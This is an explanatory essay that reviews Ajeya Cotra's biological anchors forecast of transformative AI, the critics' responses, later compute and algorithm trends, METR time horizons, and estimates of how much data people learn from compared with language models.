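Cotra tested the idea against a smaller problem, that of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. By her formula, training a neural network with 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million, which would explain why no one had done it. But if training needs only one data point for each byte of a mouse's genome, which at 750 million bytes is about as big as a human's, the cost drops below $3 million. Several groups had attempted this kind of learning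 without success, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The evolution anchor covers the possibility that researchers will have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Cotra estimated that neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She represented the average ancestor by a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

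10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Today's seven or eight billion people do nearly as much computation per second as all those worms, but there were far fewer people for most of human history.

Cotra thought researchers could probably search more efficiently than evolution did. Natural populations were much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution did in one second. If AI were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She still left the estimate at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as any that took place in cells before neurons evolved.

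### Weighing the anchors

Cotra called assigning weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She started with the highest anchor, the amount of computation done by evolution. She gave a 90% chance that this much or less would be enough, since AI could already recognise objects and control movement after vastly less computation than evolution had used. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. She thought someone could reasonably put this at 25%, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

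She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and divided that among the cheaper anchors.

| Anchor | Calculation | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's speed × 32 years × 1,000, then raised because cheap training had not worked | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model's speed × data points × 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
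| Genome | Same formula with 750 million parameters and a horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Model's speed × data points × 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Model's speed × data points × 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Speed of all ancestors' nervous systems × time since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
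| None of these is enough | No estimate | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Some popular accounts give different numbers. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought the shortcuts could plausibly bring a horizon of months down to hours or days, but were less likely to bring it down to seconds. She also tried giving all the anchors equal weight, and then using only the three neural network ones. The median date stayed about the same each time, although equal weights noticeably changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years. Most of the criticism was about the weights. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, and others thought transformative AI would take at least as much computation as the evolution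 anchor.

### From FLOP to a year

The second step depends on three trends. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises the two that determine how much compute a project can afford. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based this limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

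The third trend is algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of a well-known 2012 one with 44 times less training compute, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed longer halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can't tune their methods to a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can to a narrow benchmark. She also limited the total improvement, with limits ranging from a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She wrote that she had spent less time on this trend than on any other main part of her model, and Alexander, in his retrospective, attributes most of the forecast's later error to it.

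The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. Between 2020 and 2045 the price of computing halves ten times, so a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10¹⁷. One per cent of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy today, is $300 billion, which pays for 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2045. By then algorithmic progress has cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000, the assumed limit for this anchor, from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³¹. A transformative model therefore becomes affordable around 2045 if the anchor's median is right. By the same arithmetic, the long-horizon median becomes affordable in the 2060s, and the evolution median does not become affordable this century.

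Cotra did this for the full range of possible requirements, not just the medians. For each year, she calculated the share of the weighted distribution that lay below the amount of computation the richest project could afford, and used it as the probability of transformative AI by then. She gave a 10% chance that every anchor was too low and assumed that, in that case, transformative AI would not arrive before 2100, so the probability could never rise above 90%.

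The model puts the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for the early years, when an unforeseen obstacle such as regulation could hold AI back even if the computing was affordable. She thought they were too low for later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI besides scaling up the methods of 2020.

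Open Philanthropy was most interested in whether transformative AI might arrive early. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years, and the organisation wanted to know whether there was a good case for that. If there was, it would put more money into reducing the risks from AI, and it could make more specific bets because the institutions and methods that mattered might already be recognisable. Cotra estimated about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median date near 2050.

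## How well has the biological anchors forecast held up?

Cotra's median date for transformative AI, about 2050, is still more than 20 years away, so events have not yet proved it right or wrong, but forecasters have moved away from it. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. People who name later dates mostly expect present methods to fail, whereas Cotra assumed they would succeed.

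Cotra built her date from separate forecasts of prices, spending and methods. Six years of data now show how those turned out.

### The anchors beside today's largest training runs

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra may have doubled that. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations.

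Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, and a FLOP achieves more now than it did then. Forecasters adjust for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. In Alexander's figures, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that multiplies efficiency by 3⁶, or about 730, so 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020.

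| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁷ FLOP | Compared with 7 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A childhood, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | Passed 1,000 times over | Passed 700,000 times over |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10 times more needed | Passed 70 times over |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 10,000 times more | 14 times more |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 million times more | 4,000 times more |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 million times more | 40,000 times more |
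| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 100 billion times more | 140 million times more |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times more | 140 billion times more |

Whether AI has passed the lifetime anchor depends on how fast algorithms have improved. At the rate Cotra assumed, a factor of roughly 1.3 a year, six years of progress would make training only about 5 times more efficient, and the largest training run would still be just short of the anchor's median.

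AI passed the unadjusted childhood figure years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times Cotra's figure for a childhood. GPT-4 did not transform the economy. This shows that a network trained with as much computation as a child's brain performs does not necessarily become as capable as an adult. Cotra never assumed it would, which is why she multiplied the figure by 1,000.

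The reason GPT-4 fell short is less clear. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a childhood. GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a childhood's computation if the top of that range is right, but even GPT-3's used 30 times a childhood's computation if the bottom is right. GPT-4 could have fallen short because the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's best guess, or because AI training uses computation inefficiently.

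A person and a language model also use their computation very differently. Cotra estimates that a person could read about 3 billion tokens in 32 years. If the brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, it uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token. DeepSeek's 2026 model was trained on 11,000 times as much text, but used only about a thousandth as much computation on each token. Its training compute was nearly ten times the brain's total over those 32 years, but that alone gives little reason to expect the model to have a person's abilities.

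The largest model is not necessarily the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the statement, noted that Anthropic's biggest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

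Companies have also used much of their computing for experiments, so a forecast based on what the richest project can afford may overstate how much computing goes into any one model.

### Predicted and actual growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, measures most of the trends Cotra had to forecast. The figure for algorithms is the one Alexander uses, also from Epoch AI's research.

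| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times since 2023 |
| Spending on the largest training run | Fast until 2025, then 1.4 times | 3.5 times since 2020 |
| Training compute (the two rows above multiplied) | 1.9 times after 2025 | 5 times since 2020 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 3 times |

Cotra did best on the price of computing. She expected it to halve every 2.5 years, and it has halved every 1.7 years since 2023. Prices hardly moved until mid-2024, but a new generation of Nvidia chips then roughly doubled the computing power a dollar could buy.

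Spending is harder to grade because Cotra expected it to rise quickly at first. Alexander considers her forecast "pretty close" and credits her with foreseeing the boom in data centres. Her assumption that spending on the largest training runs would grow only 1.4 times a year from 2025 onwards looks less accurate so far. Epoch AI reports on its *Publications* page that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include running models for customers as well as training them, but spending on the largest training runs would grow as slowly as she assumed only if their share of the total shrank rapidly.

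Part of the extra spending went on longer training runs, which Alexander lists among the factors Cotra left out. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so Cotra's dollar budget covers this in principle. But this growth in run length cannot continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. It expects compute growth could slow after 2027 unless companies use more chips at once.

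Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithms. She relied on a study of image classifiers in which the compute required halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. In the same study, the time needed by software that solves a standard set of planning problems halved every 13 months, a gain of 1.9 times a year. She also had Paul Christiano's summary of an older survey of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than this for a transformative model.

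Even if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her estimate would have been well short of tripling every year. Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander attributes the rest to image classification being an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

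### Why there are two versions of the gap

Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on a model Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, which Alexander says moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox's own figures were about 2.5-fold growth predicted and 12-fold observed.

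The two observed figures come from nearly the same calculation. Alexander multiplies 3.6-fold growth in compute by 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, while the figure of 12 multiplies 4-fold growth in compute by the same 3-fold growth in efficiency. Estimates of compute growth depend on which models are compared. Compute grew about 3.8-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Epoch AI gets fivefold a year by fitting a trend to models that were among the five largest of their time.

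The predicted figures differ more because growth in Cotra's forecast slows. Her assumptions for after 2025 give growth of about 2.4-fold a year (1.3 for price × 1.4 for spending × 1.3 for algorithms), close to the 2.5 that Crox gives for Davidson's model. Spending would have to double every year to reach 3.6, and she expected it to rise that fast only before 2025.

The choice of figure has a large effect over decades. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed to cover it is:

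years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

Steady 3.6-fold growth would have given a date ten years before Cotra's median of 2052. The 2.5-fold figure therefore better describes her forecast as a whole, and Alexander's comparison understates the forecast's error.

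### Was algorithmic progress the one wrong number?

Alexander concludes that Cotra got almost everything right except algorithmic progress, and that this one bad estimate was enough to ruin the forecast. We can test this using his own numbers. If the predicted growth was 3.6-fold and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, compute must have contributed a factor of about 2.8. Replacing each factor in turn with its measured value shows how much each error mattered.

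| | Compute | Algorithms | Combined | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Only compute corrected | 5 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Both corrected | 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 |

Correcting algorithms alone moves the forecast nine years earlier, and correcting compute alone moves it seven years earlier. Alexander used 3.6-fold growth in compute instead of Epoch AI's latest figure of 5. With his figure, correcting compute moves the forecast only about four years earlier, which is why algorithms seemed to account for most of the error. Compute becomes the larger of the two errors when the comparison is with the 1.9-fold growth that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

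The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude between sources, more than for any other quantity in his model of AI research. One difficulty is that researchers usually measure progress by the compute a model needs to reach a given pre-training loss (its error at predicting text). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models to write code and solve science problems. Better methods at that stage would make a model more useful without changing the measurement.

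Another difficulty is that the gain from a new method can depend on how much compute goes into the model. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models and added estimates for the others, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows as models get larger.

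Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% or so in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A company that increased its compute 100,000-fold would then also see "algorithmic progress", even if nobody had invented anything new. If AI companies had increased compute only as fast as Cotra expected, they would have gained less from these methods too. Part of the error that Alexander attributes to algorithms is therefore due to compute growth, but nobody has measured how much.

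Alexander also cites Crox's result that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it has the right growth rates. But Crox had also lowered Davidson's assumption about the compute needed to automate the whole economy with 2022 methods, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which is 5,000 times less. He reached the lower figure by guessing that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, then applying Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

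New growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, or about 2030 after Crox allowed for growth to slow. So about half of the change came from replacing the original requirement with one he based on what AI could already do. His result does not show that Cotra's brain-based requirement would have given the right date with better growth rates.

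### Have events tested the brain figures?

The absence of transformative AI is so far very little evidence against Cotra's biological anchors forecast. At 3.6-fold annual growth from GPT-3's total, effective compute would have reached 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year, the largest training run has already reached that level. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so its absence at this level of effective compute is what she expected. It would surprise only someone who had put most of their confidence in the lifetime anchor.

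The next few years will be more informative. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, the largest training run will pass the short-horizon median in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median around the end of 2030. If transformative AI has not arrived by the first date, Cotra's forecast would lose only a modest part of its probability, because the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have a quarter of the weight.

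Fast growth also makes errors in the brain figures matter less to the forecast date. Schneider-Joseph criticised Cotra's hundredfold penalty for the inefficiency of human designs. Removing it lowers the training requirement by a factor of about 4,000, which brings the date forward by six and a half years at 3.6-fold annual growth but by only three and a half at 10.7-fold.

Alexander finds the forecast similarly robust to how the anchors are weighted. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes when using only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He leaves open whether this was good design or good luck. Either way, a correct date would not show which anchor was right.

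The best recent evidence about any of Cotra's inputs concerns horizon length, her largest source of uncertainty, and comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Tadepalli reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

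Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the shortest training horizon, because AI has mastered tasks that take people seconds and moved on to ones that take hours without becoming AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon length, the wait for a learning signal during training, with METR's measure, the length of tasks the trained model can do. The two had already differed for OpenAI Five, which won games about ten times as long as its training horizon.

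Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token, and they can now do work that takes people many hours. If anything, that suggests models can learn more from short learning signals than Cotra feared, which favours her anchors that require less compute. The evidence is limited, though, because METR's tasks are mostly software, where a program can check the answer, and Cotra's case for long horizons was about a model that could learn new jobs and fields of research as efficiently as a person.

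### How the critics did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI would use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought that a new method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant before anyone could afford to train a model at that scale.

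Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the forecast, replied that year that the framework was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a date. If scaling up known methods would probably be enough by some year, a better method could only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods was a reason to think Cotra's median was too late, which Karnofsky could accept while keeping the framework.

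So far the forecast has erred in the direction Karnofsky's argument allows for. But Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how likely an early arrival was, and a bound doesn't give that probability. Cotra's 15% chance of arrival by 2036 looks too low if today's forecasters are roughly right. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as the current median forecast.

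By the standards of current opinion, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that either existing methods would pay off sooner than she thought or someone would invent better ones. Alexander accepts this reasoning but says that existing methods paid off sooner, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting a new paradigm. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected.

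One reader disputed this in a 2026 reply to Alexander. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model runs. GPT-5 had less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The reader argued that the shift to long reasoning was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it altered the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. Another reader answered that the shift had brought perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so its effect is small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained from training.

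Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations came around the time reasoning models appeared. They are too large to ignore, and Cotra's model had no input for them. But reasoning models are neural networks that start with the same pre-training as earlier models, so they only weakly support the claim that scaling would have to be replaced by something else.

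The same reply criticized Cotra's use of several anchors. Rough estimates can work well when each input is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel. Five such errors typically give a result that is off by a factor of about five. But averaging does not help if the inputs are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The reply compared using the evolution anchor to an economist averaging in one scenario where Christ returns and another where aliens arrive with advanced technology. The median might look sensible, but including those scenarios would give a prime minister good reason to distrust the economist's other numbers.

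The analogy is fair as a warning against treating a stable median as evidence. It is less fair as a criticism of the evolution anchor, which Cotra used as a generous upper figure and gave 10% of the weight. The reply also called Yudkowsky the better forecaster, but he had declined to give dates or probabilities that anyone could score. His task was easier than Cotra's because he only had to say that 2050 was too late, while she had to estimate how likely every year was.

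According to Alexander, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, that the report was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it does, any computing requirement eventually becomes affordable. The report's own figures don't support this objection. For the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute had to rise 11 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 2045. Three of these were to come from cheaper computing, three from better algorithms, and five from higher spending. Cheaper chips have also been the smallest of the three contributions since 2020.

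Nostalgebraist's secondary complaint was more accurate. He wrote that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things," because her result depended heavily on a forecast of algorithmic progress that had little research behind it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the criticism that has held up best. Two years after the report, he guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also argued that her model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices, rather than a range of values that could change over time. If she had given even odds to 1.3-fold and 3-fold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, half of her forecast would have moved about nine years earlier, based on the table of corrections above, and she would have seen how much depended on a number she had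 hardly researched.

### What has replaced the anchors

Cotra soon revised her own view, moving her median in 2022 from about 2050 to about 2040 and raising her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. By early 2026 she was working at METR and forecasting a more specific event, AI doing all the work of AI research with no people needed. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She added that, for the first time, she knew of no reliable trend that would rule it out in the near future.

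She reached that view by looking at METR's time horizon. It has an advantage over the brain as a starting point, because it measures what AI systems do and changes with each new model. A forecaster can extend the trend to whatever task length seems important. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, another forecasting group, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development at a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

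In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then decided that her prediction had been much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

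METR's measurements also become less certain as models improve. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once. For many of the long tasks, METR had to guess how long a person would take. Later in the year, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

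Cotra doubts that measuring tasks by how long they take one person will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. If most year-long projects are really collections of week-long ones, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep working on a project of any size. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead.

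Forecasters therefore face a version of Cotra's problem, since they do not know what time horizon would be enough. Some have turned to other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and how quickly those companies' revenue is growing. They have a clearer idea of how large a speed-up would mean that AI could replace the programmers altogether. But estimates of the current speed-up come partly from surveys of AI companies' staff, who may overestimate it.

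## How much less data do people learn from than AI models?

Cotra's neural network anchors are high partly because she expected models to keep needing far more data than people do. Published estimates that count only language put the difference at between a thousandfold and nearly a millionfold. One estimate that also counts what children see finds that a four-year-old has taken in more data than a language model.

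### Counting words

Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on a child-sized amount of text, uses the same figure as its data limit. The figure is rounded up generously, since Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, they would hear tens of millions by 13.

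Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on their circumstances. By the age of 20, that adds up to between about 30 million and 200 million words. Reading two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years would raise the upper figure to about 400 million. Even a child near the bottom of the range can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

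Cotra's figure of 3 billion tokens in 32 years is much higher because it is what a person could read, and hardly anyone reads that much.

DeepSeek's 2026 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. That is 250,000 times the BabyLM figure for a 13-year-old, about 60,000 times the total for Frank's keen reader, and about 800,000 times the total for the 20-year-old who heard the least.

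The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches similar numbers in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that people hear and see 2,000 words an hour, which gives 200 million tokens over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood. He compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That is right for the top of his range, since 200 trillion tokens would be a million times as many, but 10 trillion would be 50,000 times as many.

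The figure of a thousand comes from a 2026 conversation among the leaders of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. One of them called human learning "a thousand times better than current LLM learning" (an LLM is a large language model), because a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model gets trillions. Some accounts credit the remark to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript from The Transcript Desk, attributes it to his colleague Noam Shazeer, but the transcript is unreliable about who was speaking. It credits the same joke about having twins to Oriol Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another.

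A billion words is a high figure for a person, since hearing that many would take 83 years at Frank's top rate. Even so, a ratio of a thousand is too low for DeepSeek, which used 25 trillion words, or 25,000 times the speaker's own figure for people. The thousand is best read as a round number, given that the speaker was discussing how much more a model might learn from each example.

Ratios like these also go out of date. Frank compared people with GPT-3 and with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on about a trillion tokens, and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. DeepSeek has since used 33 times as much text as Chinchilla. The gap grew because developers had more text and chips and found it worthwhile to use them, not because children hear less or models have become worse at learning. The ratio therefore partly measures how much data a developer chose to use, which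 can be far more than a model needs for any particular ability.

These ratios also don't compare people and models at the same level of performance, as a fair measure of sample efficiency would. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming that no 13-year-old could, and part of its training data went into learning to do that. A child may still do better at other things. Frank adds that researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with plenty of help, so their test results are hard to compare.

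### Counting what the eyes take in

Yann LeCun argues that a count of words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he estimated how much a child has seen by the age of four:

2,000,000 optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received 57 times as much data as the model.

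LeCun's figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second for each optic nerve fibre is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information cells in guinea pigs' retinas send in response to natural kinds of images. They estimated from this that a human retina, which has about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits per second. That is 10 bits per second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see largely the same scene. If the second eye adds 20% to the first eye's data instead of doubling it, a four-year-old has received about 86 trillion bytes.

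LeCun's ratio of 57 then falls to about 4. Comparing the four-year-old with a newer DeepSeek model lowers it to 1.3, because that model's 33 trillion tokens take up 66 trillion bytes. A 12-year-old, after about 200 million waking seconds, has received 300 trillion bytes, between four and five times as much as the DeepSeek model.

Another correction raises the child's data relative to the model's. English text carries only about 1 bit of information per character, so a four-character token holds about 4 bits, although it takes 16 bits to store. This reduces DeepSeek's text to about 17 trillion bytes, and the 12-year-old has had 18 times as much. But a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so the child's 300 trillion bytes include a good deal of repetition. A full comparison would also have to add the images, sound and video that developers use to train many leading models.

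Patel measures sensory input in tokens and gets a very different result. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood. At 100 billion, DeepSeek's model still had 330 times as much data as the person. The 100 billion figure agrees with the retinal measurements only if each token stands for more than 20,000 bits of what the eyes send to the brain. People who think a learner can use only the gist of a scene, not the fine detail, will prefer Patel's unit to LeCun's. The choice of unit changes the ratio by a factor of thousands.

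### Growing up without sight or hearing

Patel responds to people who count sensory data by arguing that those born without a sense may lack the skills that depend on it but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Someone blind from birth receives none of the data in LeCun's calculation. Yet blind children neither fall far behind in general nor need vastly more language, as we would expect if the quantity of visual data explained why children learn so well from so few words.

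Patel cites no study, but the basic claim is hardly in doubt for blindness. Deafblindness would be a stronger test because it removes the two senses that carry the most information. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and earned a university degree. But she could see and hear for those first 19 months, and many people who are deafblind from birth have other medical conditions, which makes it harder to tell the effect of the missing senses alone.

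Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages and a child of fluent signers may see a great deal of signing.

Blindness is good evidence against LeCun's estimate as an explanation, because it removes most of the bytes and leaves the ability intact. It is weaker evidence against the importance of the senses in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around, hears things happen and gets answers from people. A small amount of that experience might teach more about what words mean than a large amount of text.

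### Tests that limit the data

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the amount of data and seeing how well a model does with it. Entrants in the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, train models on either 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt and the other organisers reported that, on the contest's own tests of grammar and sentence understanding, the best entries in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. But Margondai and colleagues write that even systems designed to learn from about as much data as a child gets rarely match models trained on far more.

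Grammar is also the easier part of what a child learns. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of language could produce at best incoherent text, and could not pick up a new task from instructions or examples. A five-year-old can learn a new task either way. So the gap appears to be much smaller for grammar than for flexible reasoning. Frank also worried that a contest of this kind could underrate the models' designs, because people talk with children about things in front of the child, and collections of such conversations are too small to train a language model.

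Video games allow a closer comparison, since a program and a person can play the same game for the same time. The Atari 100k test gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 old console games, or about two hours of play per game at normal speed. Programs start with no knowledge of the games. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses those predictions to plan. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games.

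Researchers usually summarise the results on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human score is 1. EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. The mean is so much higher because of a few enormous wins:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
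| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

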